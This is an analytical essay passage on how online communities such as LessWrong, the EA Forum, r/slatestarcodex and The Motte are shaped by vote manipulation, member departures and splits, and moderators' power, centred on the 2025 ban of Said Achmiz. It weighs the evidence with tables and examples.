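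Eugine_Nier manipulated the forum rather than capturing it. He influenced who stayed and which comments people saw, but he never controlled the rules, and the moderators opposed him throughout. They could undo what he did, but only slowly, because they were volunteers working with old, complicated code.

Under the current vote weights, a member with 9,000 karma could take 8 points off each comment instead of 1. But ten new sockpuppet accounts together would have only slightly more voting power than one strong vote from an established member.

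### When nobody breaks a rule

LessWrong's head moderator described a different kind of concentration in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, a 2025 post explaining why he was banning a prolific critic. In his account, someone leaves a critical question under a post, and it gets upvotes because people rarely downvote questions. The author replies and the argument continues, but fewer people vote on each further reply. About three levels down, nearly all the votes come from the moderators and a very small number of extremely active users who take a strong interest in that critic's comments.

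He wrote that if the moderators don't vote, the scores on the critic's replies rise and those on the author's fall. If they do vote, scores swing wildly in both directions, because everyone still voting has a vote that counts for a lot. Authors then mistake the opinion of a few people for the site's.

He was not confident that his explanation was right, and he wrote, "I do not look at vote data". Moderators look at individual votes only when they suspect serious abuse. He was also a party to a long dispute and was defending his decision to end it. His account is plausible because it fits the vote weights and the falling number of voters, but it is an impression.

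If he is right, an author who is voted down deep in a thread has much the same experience as Eugine_Nier's targets, whose comments were voted down for reasons that had little to do with what most readers thought. But Eugine_Nier went through people's old comments and voted against them because of who had written them. The devoted users in a deep thread may have read every word and voted honestly on each comment, without knowing that hardly anyone else was voting.

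This makes the second kind harder to detect. A count of downvotes exposed Eugine_Nier immediately because he had cast far more than anyone else. Five regulars who each cast a few strong votes in the same thread would not stand out. The moderators are in an awkward position, since by this account they are among the few who decide the score.

### What each defence costs

Tying vote limits to karma, as the old downvote limit did, gives the most votes to the people who already have the most power. A flat limit, say 50 votes a week, would treat everyone alike, but it would restrict honest people who read and vote a lot, and someone with sockpuppets could get around it. In 2016 members also suggested letting only users with at least 250 karma vote. That would make using sockpuppets much more work, but it would leave fewer voters, and one member suspected that part of the problem was regular users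 voting too little. Closing voting on old comments would protect people's histories, but LessWrong's members value discussion of posts that are years old.

Detection works well against a lone mass voter. LessWrong now forbids mass voting and voting with sockpuppets, and it can bar offenders from voting. Detection reduces privacy because someone has to look at who voted for what. To limit this, usually only one moderator examines the data and reports to the others. There is also no clear line between mass downvoting and honestly disliking much of what someone writes. In 2014 Kaj_Sotala refused to reverse the votes against another member because the evidence of abuse was less certain.

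Agreement votes address a different problem, which is that people downvote good comments they disagree with. Readers can upvote a comment and separately mark that they disagree with it. Comments with high karma but low agreement are evidence that a forum's users still reward arguments they reject. But people can use both votes to mean "I disagree". Some users complained that they now had to make two judgments about every comment, and one found the disagreement scores so discouraging that they felt like leaving. Three regulars can also dominate both scores as easily as they can dominate a single score.

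Equal weights would do most for newcomers. The reply with eight upvotes from newcomers and three strong downvotes from regulars would have these scores under different rules:

| Rule | Newcomers | Regulars | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current weights | +8 | −27 | −19 |
| Strong votes worth at most 5 points | +8 | −15 | −7 |
| No strong votes | +8 | −6 | +2 |
| One point per person | +8 | −3 | +5 |

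But if one person controls all eight newcomer accounts, equal weights would let that person decide the vote, while the current weights let the three regulars outvote them. Language models have made such accounts cheaper to run, which strengthens the case for keeping some difference in weight. Capping each vote at 5 points is a compromise, though the three regulars would still win in this example.

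The EA Forum's users debated weighted votes in April 2025 in a thread called *Poll*. Toby Tremlett, who co-wrote the forum's policy on AI text, defended them because he thought they keep moderation manageable and that people with high karma usually have good judgment about posts. He had not seen strong downvotes suppress much good material, but he could imagine the system going wrong if high-karma users came to represent an old orthodoxy that newer users wanted to leave behind. Another user replied that the forum gets only about 10 posts and 30 comments on a typical day, few enough for people to moderate without karma. Tremlett answered that the system also has to work during sudden crises, such as the collapse of FTX.

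Tremlett's experience is relevant, but a moderator who shares the regulars' tastes would probably agree with most of their downvotes even if those downvotes hid good work. Blind ratings of heavily downvoted comments would be better evidence.

A more limited change would let weighted votes rank comments but not hide them. One EA Forum user compared hiding a comment to ending a debate in a parliament, which usually requires more than a simple majority. If hiding a comment required downvotes from two thirds of the voters, the reply in the example would stay visible, since only 3 of the 11 voted against it. But a few sockpuppets could then keep bad comments visible.

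LessWrong could also check its head moderator's impression without revealing how anyone voted. It could publish what share of all vote points at each depth of a thread came from the ten heaviest voters, and list the moderators' share separately.

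## Departures, splits and moves to new sites

A forum's average opinion can shift when people leave, even if nobody who stays changes their mind. Croatian Wikipedia became more one-sided partly because its critics gave up, and several of the LessWrong users Eugine_Nier targeted thought his downvotes had driven people off the site. Forum members still call this process "evaporative cooling", after Yudkowsky's *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007).

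### How departures change a group

Yudkowsky argued that a group under strain loses its most sceptical members first and becomes more extreme, because those members had been restraining the others. He compared this to how physicists cool a cloud of atoms by trapping it behind an energy barrier slightly too high for the average atom to cross. The fastest atoms escape and take more than their share of the energy, so the rest are colder.

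Suppose the 100 members of a forum rate their confidence in a research programme from 0 to 10. Forty choose 0, forty choose 5 and twenty choose 10, which gives an average of 4. After a quarrel, half of those at 0 leave. The average is now 400/80, or 5, though every remaining member holds the same view as before. If people keep leaving from the sceptical end, the average keeps rising:

| | At 0 | At 5 | At 10 | Average | Share at 10 |
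|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 40 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Half of those at 0 leave | 20 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| The rest of those at 0 leave | 0 | 40 | 20 | 6.7 | 33% |
| Half of those at 5 leave | 0 | 20 | 20 | 7.5 | 50% |

*Invented numbers.*

The twenty enthusiasts have gone from a fifth of the forum to half of it without recruiting anyone, because other members left. The first departures alone bring them to a quarter, roughly the share at which committed minorities began to change the group's convention in the experiment by Centola and colleagues. That experiment did not test whether minorities can change beliefs.

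Departures can also make a forum more moderate. If the twenty people at 10 had left instead, the average would have fallen to 2.5. The number of departures is therefore of little use for judging how a forum changed unless one also knows what the people who left thought.

A second process, group polarization, affects the people who stay. They talk to one another and end up with more extreme versions of the views they started with. In *Extremism and Social Learning*, Glaeser and Sunstein (2009) attribute much of this polarization to people giving too little thought to where their information comes from. For example, someone who hears the same argument from five friends may count it five times, although all five read it in one place.

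Departures and changes of mind can reinforce each other. If the forty members at 5 hear fewer objections after the first departures and move to 6, the average rises from 5 to 5.5. Departures then account for two thirds of the total rise since the start, and changed minds for the rest. Only someone who had followed the same members over time could tell the two effects apart.

### How good the evidence for evaporative cooling is

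Yudkowsky tried to explain why cults often seem to become stronger after a prophecy fails. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, in which people who have given up a lot for a belief find it too painful to admit a mistake, and so believe more strongly. It came from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by three psychologists about a group near Chicago that expected flying saucers to rescue it from a flood. Yudkowsky noticed that one member left as soon as the saucers failed to arrive, and suggested that the first to leave are probably the relative sceptics.

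*When Prophecy Fails* now looks unreliable. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed archives to show that the leader recanted, the group dissolved and its recruiting stopped. Researchers who studied other failed prophecies generally did not find the stronger belief and recruiting that the book described. Among the Jehovah's Witnesses, another of Yudkowsky's examples, they found that failed predictions reduced recruiting. Kelly also argues that scholars have overestimated how often such groups survive, because defunct groups are harder to find and study.

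When moderates leave a group, the remaining members are still more extreme on average, but these findings weaken the case that this often produces a stronger, more fanatical group. The group may break up instead.

Yudkowsky's most relevant example for online forums is a mailing list for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. A small left-wing group insulted every libertarian on the list. Most of the libertarians left, most of the others stopped posting, and the list moved substantially to the left. He doubted that the group had planned this. The story is one participant's recollection, without any counts, but it describes how a group could gain influence without votes, fake accounts or moderator powers, by being unpleasant enough to its opponents for long enough.

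His main advice was to hold off on ejecting a dissenter until well after it seems justified, because once that person is gone, the next most unusual member becomes the oddball. He thought even an articulate troll can be useful, since milder critics look reasonable by comparison. But he thought a technical mailing list has to exclude people who lack the background if it is to get any work done, and he admitted that his theory of moderation "may not have served me too well in practice".

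### The Culture War Thread

A well-documented split among people close to LessWrong began on r/slatestarcodex, a Reddit forum for readers of Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander described it in *RIP Culture War Thread* (2019). Arguments about subjects such as Trump, race and gender were taking over the forum, so its moderators confined them to a single thread that other readers could skip. Most of the forum went back to subjects like medicine and cognitive science, but the thread grew to thousands of comments a week and became a community of its own, some of whose members had never heard of the blog.

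Critics of the thread said the far right dominated it. Alexander disagreed, citing his readers' survey, in which 51 percent of the thread's participants placed themselves left of centre and 49 percent right. Only about 14 percent viewed Trump even somewhat favourably, compared with about 40 percent of Americans. But few of those on the right were ordinary conservatives, and more were libertarians or neoreactionaries. Seven percent of participants identified as alt-right, and 13 percent were against homosexuality. Alexander also classified ten random comments and found four neutral, three left-wing and three right-wing.

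Ten comments are far too few to settle the matter. The survey is better evidence, but it probably missed many people who came from elsewhere on Reddit. Like LessWrong's surveys, it also can't show who wrote most of the comments. Alexander admitted that he rarely read the thread.

Critics held Alexander responsible although he had not created the forum and had almost no part in running it. He reported that people posted his real name, told his friends to abandon him and offered money for information that would discredit him. One person pretended to be a patient to get him fired from the clinic where he worked. He had what he called a nervous breakdown. Alexander gave few specifics and hardly any links, to avoid encouraging the people responsible, and he acknowledged that this made his story harder to prove. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described similar attacks in *De-sneering my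 life* and called Alexander a more central target of the same critics than himself. Aaronson's account supports Alexander's, though Aaronson admires Alexander's blog.

Around October 2018, Alexander asked the moderators to move the thread to a forum with no connection to his name. One moderator, who taught at a college, also felt the connection put his job at risk. Opponents replied that most of the comments were inoffensive and that closing the thread would reward harassment. The senior moderators and other people involved voted 5 to 4 to close it. Agreeing on the details took three months, and the thread closed in early 2019.

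If Alexander's account is right, harassment ended a whole category of discussion for reasons unrelated to the quality of the arguments. The harassers gained no lasting say over anything else on the forum, and the moderators made the decision themselves, so this wasn't capture. But it shows that people can pressure a forum by targeting one identifiable person. Alexander advised anyone who wants to host wide-ranging political discussion to consider staying anonymous and to look for other vulnerabilities, such as advertisers and payment processors. The AI safety forums could hardly stay anonymous, since their staff and funders are publicly known.

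### The Motte and its offshoots

Three moderators who wanted to keep the discussion going opened r/TheMotte. A week later its top post had 4,243 comments, and Alexander thought the thread had survived the move intact. The original forum, r/slatestarcodex, also survived. A reader of Alexander's current blog, Astral Codex Ten, later praised the subreddit's good faith and thoughtfulness but had not been there long enough to say whether it had improved.

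In September 2022, The Motte left Reddit for its own website. ZorbaTHut, one of its founders, had at first told members only that Reddit's administrators were "paying attention to us now", according to a comment in *Small-Scale Question Sunday for October 9, 2022* (2022). *Community fission*, Reagle's lecture on communities that left Reddit, includes a fuller explanation. ZorbaTHut wrote that Reddit had become increasingly hostile and had removed a comment for discussing the meaning of different kinds of parentheses, probably meaning the triple parentheses that antisemites put around Jewish names. ZorbaTHut added that on its own servers the community would answer to nobody less powerful than a government.

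Some members welcomed the move. One wrote in *Small-Scale Question Sunday for September 04, 2022* (2022) that they had already given up on Reddit because the limits on speech kept tightening and the rules were deliberately opaque. In this case, the move brought The Motte a user. Soon afterwards, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 244* reported that The Motte's main weekly thread had 1,766 comments and was still growing. This count can't be compared directly with the 4,243 of 2019 because the thread was unfinished.

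Most of the other groups that split off did so for reasons not directly about politics, according to one member's summary in The Motte's *Thought this would be useful*. CultureWarRoundup favoured right-wing views, but its founders mainly wanted a different style of argument. DataSecretLox formed in the summer of 2020, mostly from readers of the blog's open threads and its Reddit forum. TheSchism, however, was meant as an explicitly political split. It followed arguments about Kyle Rittenhouse, who shot three people during unrest in Wisconsin in August 2020. The member also recalled one or two explicitly right-wing splits, each by a single person, but could no longer find them.

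Nobody seems to have surveyed The Motte's politics in a way that can be compared with the 2019 figures, so the only evidence of a shift is members' impressions. One member complained about a growing number of people with niche opinions, often associated with the right, who treated any challenge as simply wrong and did not learn the site's habits of argument. If that member is right, arrivals changed the site at least as much as departures did. This differs from evaporative cooling, although the result may look the same to long-time members.

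Another member of The Motte concluded from several such moves that, unless the organisers close or severely restrict the old forum, few people follow them and the new site becomes "a dwindling group of ever witchier witches". Witches, in this community's slang, are people with taboo opinions. The Motte's organisers took an established community with them, which may be why it did not dwindle immediately. Reagle's lecture includes a less durable site, Ovarit, which moderators from r/GenderCritical launched a month after Reddit banned that feminist forum in 2020. Ovarit attracted over 1,600 users within weeks, but its closure was announced in April 2025.

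### How LessWrong recovered

LessWrong's decline began with the loss of individual writers rather than a faction. Yudkowsky had finished his main series of essays by 2010, and Alexander, one of the site's most popular authors, started Slate Star Codex in 2013. Other members moved to Facebook, Tumblr or their own blogs. Writers who can attract readers anywhere have the least to lose by leaving a forum, and their departure does it a lot of harm. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* counts 24,485 people other than Alexander who have contributed to his blogs, mostly by commenting, which gives some idea of how much discussion followed one writer.

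Meanwhile, Eugine_Nier's downvoting was making the site that they had left less pleasant for those who remained.

The number of people who answered the annual surveys doesn't track this decline, as the totals listed in *2022 Survey Results* show:

| Year | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 |
| 2011 | 1,090 |
| 2012 | 1,195 |
| 2013 | 1,636 |
| 2014 | 1,503 |
| 2016 | 3,083 |
| 2017 | about 300 |
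| 2020 | 61 |
| 2022 | 186 |

The survey received the most responses in 2016, when members were complaining that the site was dying. That year's organisers had sought out people who had moved to other blogs and sites. It received the fewest in 2020, more than two years after the relaunch. The totals mostly reflect how widely each organiser advertised the survey. In 2022, for example, 172 of the 186 responses arrived in the first week.

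The recovery began with a few members who thought the community needed a shared place again. In late 2016 Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, argued on LessWrong that people scattered across many blogs could not easily build on one another's arguments. A member called Vaniver had been trying to organise improvements to the site, and in 2017 Oliver Habryka joined and took over most of the work. The team imported the old posts and comments into new software and opened a public beta that September. They promised that users with more than 1,000 karma would vote on whether the new version should replace the old site. If they voted no, the old site would probably become an archive. The new version took over LessWrong's address in 2018.

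The team rebuilt the site's software and moderation, and new writers joined, but not everyone who had left came back. Alexander still writes mainly on his own blog, although nearly half of respondents to the 2022 LessWrong survey had also taken his survey. Only a quarter had taken an earlier LessWrong survey, which suggests that many of the site's users were new, though many older members may never have answered one.

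The departures weakened LessWrong, but later surveys found no lasting change in its members' politics, so evaporative cooling is a poor description of this episode. For a few years the site was probably easier to capture, since a handful of accounts could dominate the voting and nobody was paid to stop them. The relaunch greatly reduced that risk by giving control to a small professional team, but it also left any group wanting to capture the site with fewer people to win over.

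### What happened after Reddit banned communities

Researchers have measured departures more carefully on Reddit, where whole communities left on a known date. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) examines what happened on Reddit after it banned r/fatpeoplehate, whose members ridiculed overweight people, and the racist forum r/CoonTown in 2015. To estimate what would have happened without a ban, the researchers matched each of 25,558 users of these forums with someone who posted in similar places and had an account of about the same age, karma and activity.

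| | Users of the banned forum | Matched users |
|---|---|---|
| r/fatpeoplehate: stopped posting on Reddit | 21.2% | 10.5% |
| r/fatpeoplehate: deleted their account | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| r/CoonTown: stopped posting on Reddit | 19.3% | 15.7% |
| r/CoonTown: deleted their account | 21.3% | 13.4% |

*Figures from Chandrasekharan and colleagues.*

Most users stayed, and they kept posting about as much as the matched users. To measure hate speech, the researchers listed words that were unusually common in the two forums, then removed by hand the ones that people mostly used for something other than hate speech. Before the bans, the forums' users wrote the remaining words far more often than the matched users. Afterwards the gap shrank by 91 percent for r/fatpeoplehate and 81 percent for r/CoonTown. With the longer, unfiltered lists, it shrank by 82 and 59 percent.

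Some of this fall in hate speech was almost automatic, because the users had lost the forums where it was normal. They became more active in over a thousand other Reddit forums, but the bans caused no significant rise in hate speech there, and replacement forums soon closed or died out. However, a list of known words would miss any new slang that users invented to avoid attention.

The study could not follow people who left Reddit. According to BBC News' *Reddit troll ban helped cut hateful speech*, the researchers thought the ban had made these users "someone else's problem" and had probably not made the internet as a whole less hateful.

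*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two Reddit communities to their new sites. In November 2017 Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, and its members moved to incels.co. In February 2020 Reddit stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting, and they moved to thedonald.win. The leaders of both forums backed the moves.

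The researchers collected over 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each move. For each daily measure, such as the number of posts, they fitted this equation:

y = α₀ + β₀t + αi + βit

Here t is the number of days since Reddit acted, and i is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The equation describes one straight line before the move and another after it. α is the difference between the two lines on the day of the move, and β is the change in slope. The researchers left out the 15 days on either side of the move, when activity was erratic.

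| Daily level on the fitted lines | The_Donald, before → after | Incels, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 26,650 → 12,234 | 4,840 → 2,189 |
| Active users | 7,593 → 2,819 | 960 → 183 |
| Newcomers | 215 → 137 | 225 → 10 |

*Calculated from the coefficients of Horta Ribeiro and colleagues.*

The average user posted more on the new sites, mainly because casual members had not come along. The researchers looked at users who had kept the same name, 8,651 from The_Donald and 286 from Incels. These people had already been far more active than average on Reddit, and they typically posted less after the move. This resembles evaporative cooling, except that the people who dropped out were the least active, and nobody knows whether they were also the most moderate.

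Changes in what people wrote were less consistent. The researchers used Google's Perspective software to estimate how rude or disrespectful each post was, and looked at posts that mentioned the community's usual targets, such as Democrats or feminism. In The_Donald, the share of these posts rated highly toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42 percent of its earlier average. Among users who kept their usernames and wrote toxic posts both before and after the move, the toxic share rose by about a third. Departures can't explain that increase, because it compares the same people before and after. Incels showed no significant change in toxicity.

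The_Donald's members may have become more radical, or may have started writing what Reddit's rules had kept them from writing. The researchers connect the increase with the loss of Reddit's moderation. The killing of George Floyd in May 2020 could also have affected the results, but the increase remained when the researchers excluded the period after it.

### What a split costs, and who pays

These studies suggest that removing a disruptive group can protect the original forum and shrink the group, but that those who move may behave worse. The net effect is uncertain even for The_Donald. If the 42 percent rise had applied to all its posts, the community would still have produced about a third fewer toxic posts a day, because it was posting less than half as much. But a smaller group with fewer casual members might do more harm per person, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues write that nobody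 yet knows how such measures relate to real-world harm.

The loss of newcomers is the finding most likely to apply to an AI alignment forum. Reddit brought people to The_Donald and Incels, and LessWrong's homepage, which thousands of people read, similarly brings readers to alignment researchers who post there. A researcher who moves to a new site loses that source of readers. Well-known writers can overcome this, as Alexander did, but a little-known critic who leaves in frustration probably can't. The forum then loses the criticism, and few people read it elsewhere.

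The results on toxicity apply much less well. Reddit had sanctioned these communities for abuse, whereas people who leave an AI safety forum may be busy, bored or tired of an argument. They usually leave one at a time, and many keep publishing in journals or on their own sites. A research group that loses its critics could also become badly one-sided while staying polite, and software that measures rudeness would not detect this.

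The question is most pressing for the EA Forum, where usage has fallen since early 2023. In December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, a user posted *EA is probably undergoing "Evaporative Cooling" right now*. The fall in usage alone isn't enough to tell whether that was right. The forum could find out by surveying the same members every year, even after they leave, on questions such as how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. If the average estimate among active members rose while those who stayed kept giving the same answers, departures would explain the change.

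## Moderators' power and the checks on it

Yudkowsky argued in his 2009 essay *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* that good online communities mostly die because they refuse to defend themselves. In his account, a fool joins and members waste more and more time replying. The most interesting people get bored and leave, which makes the discussion worse. If a moderator proposes to remove the fool, others object to censorship, and the fool stays. Yudkowsky thought that people accused moderators of abusing their power far more often than moderators actually did so. He urged LessWrong's members to downvote bad comments without agonising over it.

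Weeding out users can also ruin a forum. Eugine_Nier described his mass downvoting as "weeding", and Croatian Wikipedia's administrators drove out their critics. A forum needs moderators who can act without winning a debate first, but it also needs a way to stop them if they start removing people for their conclusions.

### What moderators and authors can do

LessWrong's moderators prefer to start with a comment offering advice or a warning. Head moderator Oliver Habryka writes in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* that this should ideally take no more than ten minutes. If it doesn't work, moderators can limit how often someone writes, separately from the automatic limits based on karma. They can also ban people from the site, which takes away their votes.

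Authors also have moderation powers. Since 2018, an author with 50 karma has been able to ban people from commenting on their Personal blogposts, and one with 2,000 karma can do the same on Frontpage posts, according to Zack M. Davis's *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026). The moderators hoped for an "archipelago" in which writers with different standards ran their own spaces on one site. Someone banned by one author can still talk to everyone else.

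Authors can also use this power to keep out the people most likely to find their mistakes, and later readers may take the silence for agreement. The problem is worst with posts that try to change the forum's norms. In 2023 the moderator Raemon was uneasy about two posts by Duncan Sabien, a popular author. One set out the "basics" of good discussion while Sabien had Davis blocked. The other seemed to be aimed at Said Achmiz, who could not reply to it. Raemon leaned towards requiring that everyone be allowed to comment on such posts, according to an appendix to Habryka's announcement.

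The ten most-read authors on AI strategy could all ban the same critic from commenting on their posts without any moderator being involved. The critic could still publish posts, but most readers would never see the criticism beside the arguments it addressed.

### Eight years of warnings

Achmiz has commented on LessWrong since 2010 and helped build GreaterWrong, an alternative way to read the site. He often asked authors for a definition or an example, and when the answer didn't satisfy him, he kept asking. The dispute over this habit lasted about eight years.

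| When | What happened | Words in the thread |
|---|---|---|
| About 2017 | Moderators asked Achmiz for more tact. He replied that this would make commenting not worth his while. | |
| 2018 | The moderator Ben Pace issued a long warning. | 32,000 |
| About 2019 | Habryka wrote some 40 comments arguing that Achmiz's style was corrosive. | 35,000 |
| 2023 | After a conflict between Achmiz and Sabien, Raemon limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. | 64,000 |
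| 2025 | An author banned Achmiz from his posts, and users argued about whether authors should have this power. | 61,000 |
| 2025 | A month later, Habryka banned Achmiz from the site for three years. | |

*Dates before 2023 are approximate. Word counts are Habryka's and include everyone's comments.*

The four threads total about 192,000 words. Habryka estimated that he had spent around 100 hours on Achmiz almost every year since taking over.

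In 2023 Raemon described most of Achmiz's comments as reasonable and good, and called him law-abiding because he followed specific instructions even when he disagreed with them. But Achmiz was among the most complained-about users, and Raemon thought the harm came from the cumulative effect of his comments. If moderators step in when behaviour reaches 3 on a badness scale from 0 to 10, someone who keeps scoring 2.9 never gives them a clear reason to act.

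Achmiz disputes parts of this record. Habryka says the moderators asked Achmiz to stop implying that authors owed him answers, and that he refused. In his reply to the announcement, Achmiz points out that the comment Habryka links to as evidence was only an announcement that moderators would strongly downvote his low-effort comments, and contained no request. He also objects to Habryka's claim that he had failed to "understand" good commenting, saying that the two simply disagreed about what it was.

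### Habryka's case for the ban

Habryka wanted LessWrong to avoid two ways in which online communities go bad. In the "LinkedIn attractor", people protect one another's reputations, so nobody says anything critical. His example is doctors who band together to block a study of which of them are most effective. In the "sneer attractor", people bond by mocking outsiders and never quite say what is wrong with them, so that each reader can fill in a different complaint. Habryka accepted that Achmiz helped keep the site away from the first, but thought Achmiz pushed it towards the second, where people would venture fewer new ideas and the site would quietly die.

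His argument begins with a guess that answering a critical comment properly takes about five times as long as writing it. If a critic spends an hour writing six questions, the author needs five hours to answer them. The critic can also stop at any point without losing face, while the author feels responsible for the post. This does no harm among people who trust each other, but a persistent critic could use it to wear down almost any author, however good the work.

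The question "Can you give an example?" may express curiosity or suggest that the author has no example. In a university seminar, people can usually tell which from the tone of voice, and someone who keeps asking easily answered questions loses standing. Online, readers come and go, so few have seen the same person do it twenty times before. If the author objects to the implied accusation, the critic can say that it was only a question.

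Habryka thought it rarely worked for authors to ignore such questions. He quoted a 2020 comment in which Achmiz wrote that authors are always obliged to answer simple requests for clarification, and that readers should assume those who don't answer are ignorant. Most members reject this, but a newcomer who sees an upvoted question doesn't know that. Habryka also suspected that a few heavy voters decided the scores of comments deep in these threads.

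The moderators had encouraged authors to ban Achmiz from their own posts instead. According to Habryka, Achmiz responded by publicly arguing that authors who did so were acting in bad faith, which made the tool harder for authors to use. He behaved better for a few months after the 2023 limit, then returned to his earlier behavior. Habryka also considered putting a permanent warning on Achmiz's profile, but thought many people would find that cruel.

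He justified the severity of the ban with a standard argument from the economics of crime. If someone gains G from an offence and is caught with probability p, a penalty C deters them only if

p × C > G

To deter an offence that gains the offender 10 units, the penalty must be above 20 if moderators catch it half the time, and above 100 if they catch it one time in ten. Veiled hostility is hard to catch, so Habryka concluded that it deserves a heavier penalty than open hostility. But this calculation leaves out moderators' mistakes. They are more likely to mistakenly see veiled hostility than open hostility, and a heavier penalty makes each of these errors worse.

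### What the critics of the ban say

Davis, a friend of Achmiz and a long-standing LessWrong author, wrote about 18,000 words against the decision. His central objection is that members value LessWrong because it forces them to argue carefully, which it can only do if commenters point out the flaws in posts, including minor ones. He argues that a site that removes an unusually persistent critic will attract people who don't want their work checked.

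Davis also complains that Habryka judged how Achmiz's comments felt without asking whether they were right. One of Habryka's examples comes from a thread about a 2018 post on yeast. The author claimed that his explanation would enable readers to make hard cider. Achmiz doubted this and cited instructions warning that simple methods give poor results. If Achmiz was right, the author needed to know. Habryka later wrote that Achmiz had refused to do much thinking in that thread, but at the time Habryka had called one of Achmiz's comments there "great" and suggested making it a separate post.

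The seminar comparison also depends on Achmiz's questions having been easy to answer. He acknowledges this and invites readers to go through his requests for examples and count how often anyone readily supplied them. A sample of a hundred would probably be enough to show whether he mostly wasted authors' time or mostly found unsupported claims, and it would be better evidence than either side's impression.

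Habryka's quotation makes Achmiz's position on whether authors must reply seem harsher than it was. Later the same day in 2020, Achmiz explained that someone other than the author could answer, or link to an answer elsewhere. In 2023 he wrote that people should feel free to downvote and ignore any comment they considered unproductive, including his. But few authors would have known about these clarifications, and an upvoted, unanswered question under a post still looks bad.

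The two sides also dispute how many authors Achmiz drove away. Habryka wrote that many top authors cited Achmiz as a main reason for not posting. Davis asked one of the authors Habryka had named, Scott Alexander, who replied that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't recall any personal experience with him. Alexander later added that he trusted Habryka's account of a conversation they might have had around 2019. Jacob Falkovich, whom Habryka also named, had written in 2018 that his negative impression of Achmiz had "flipped entirely to become positive".

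But Achmiz was wrong to say that no such claim had turned out to be straightforwardly true. Habryka found a comment in which Sabien told Achmiz that he had kept an essay off LessWrong because of him. Raemon also recalled complaints from seven well-established users, one of whom gave Achmiz as the reason for leaving. Other authors have complained publicly, though at least one of them opposed a site-wide ban. The claim about many top authors therefore seems exaggerated but not baseless. Habryka said he would have made the same decision without any complaints from prominent authors.

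### The answers to Davis

Vaniver, who helped organise LessWrong's revival and sits on Lightcone's board, answered under Davis's post that making posting fun again had always been an aim of the site. He compared it to the Royal Society, the English scientific academy founded in 1660, whose members cared about manners because they wanted people to keep attending and supplying data. In his view, Davis and Achmiz ignore some of the downsides of criticism. Davis replied that he had thought the Royal Society succeeded because of the experimental method, and pointed to its motto, which means "take nobody's word for it".

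Vaniver admitted that his comparison relied mainly on one historian. Anna Salamon, whose 2016 essay had helped to inspire the revival, thought from her own reading of early sources that the Society had designed its etiquette so that people could ask how a gentleman had done his experiment without questioning his honour. This fits both views. If she was right, the Society's manners made checking easier, and a good test of any forum's rules on tone is whether they do the same.

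Another commenter thought the two sides had different kinds of objection in mind. If a proof starts a sum at 0 instead of 1, whoever wrote it will want to know, even if the rest is sound. If someone says they need to fill their car with gas, pointing out that only the tank needs filling doesn't help. Achmiz's defenders fear losing corrections like the one to the proof, while his critics say he made too many like the one about the tank.

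Davis's most practical objection is that a site-wide ban was unnecessary because authors could already ban Achmiz from their own posts. Eight users had done so, and at least one experienced user didn't know the feature existed, so the moderators could have promoted it more. A critic of Achmiz responded that authors who used it risked being called cowards. Davis supports the feature but thinks banned users should be free to criticise the ban on their own pages, as they can on Twitter. One of the people who run LessWrong has since complained that this sort of pressure leads to site bans where authors' bans would have been enough.

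Salamon supported the moderators' authority to make the decision, but she had found Achmiz's presence clearly useful and would have tried relying on authors' bans and downvotes. She could also see why a reasonable person might not want to rely on them. Readers who notice a long argument about a post may conclude that its claims are in doubt without reading the argument.

Another option was to make the 2023 limit of three comments per post per week permanent. Raemon considered Achmiz's first couple of comments on a post worthwhile and thought the harm came from the long exchanges that followed. The limit would have kept most of the benefit and prevented most of the harm. It wouldn't have stopped Achmiz from criticising authors who banned him, but moderators could have dealt with that separately. Habryka had good grounds for doing something after eight years, but his case that only a ban would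 work was weaker.

### Who can overrule the head moderator

Habryka describes LessWrong's traditional arrangement as a "unilateral dictatorship" by its head administrator, though in practice other people do much of the work. Ruby, who has led the site's team, described a group of three who worked closely together and checked with one another before larger decisions, when Habryka no longer moderated day to day. But Habryka himself decided to ban Achmiz.

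Habryka's authority goes back to the members' vote on relaunching the site. Members may not have realised how much power they were giving him, because the announcement of the vote presented him as one of three people doing the work.

Habryka told dissatisfied users that they could complain to the moderators, write a post or leave. If the stakes were high enough, they could try to persuade Yudkowsky to appoint another head moderator, or Lightcone's board to replace Habryka as chief executive. He admitted that the process for dismissing him was less clear than he would like.

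The board has three members: Habryka, Vaniver and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Habryka appointed the other two. He believed they could dismiss him, and had told them so. But a LessWrong user read the bylaws and noticed that they seemed to make Habryka the organisation's sole member, with the power to remove directors. On that reading, the board could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace the board and reappoint himself. Habryka was surprised and promised to look into it and correct the bylaws if necessary.

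A user who wanted to overturn a ban on LessWrong would have trouble working out whom to ask. *The LessWrong Team*, the site's staff page, lists Vaniver as "Admin (BDFL)", short for "benevolent dictator for life". MIRI owns the site's web address and holds the licence to users' writing, so it could probably hand the site to another team in a serious enough dispute. Vaniver, one of the few people with a say, also defended the Achmiz ban in public.

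### Why there is no panel of judges

Habryka considered recruiting a panel to judge important cases but gave three reasons against it. Good judges would need to know a lot about moderation, and their time would be expensive. He thought panel members also tend to do a half-hearted job because their salaries and reputations don't depend on how well LessWrong does. He also believed organisations often use committees to make their decisions harder to attack. He wanted people who disagreed to be able to talk to the person responsible, who could change his mind on the spot.

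Instead of setting up a panel, Habryka promised to wait at least a few days before banning any well-established user, encourage colleagues to publish their disagreements, make past decisions easier to find, and let banned users defend themselves on the site in nearly all cases. Achmiz had two weeks to comment under the announcement, and Habryka offered to append a statement of up to about 3,000 words.

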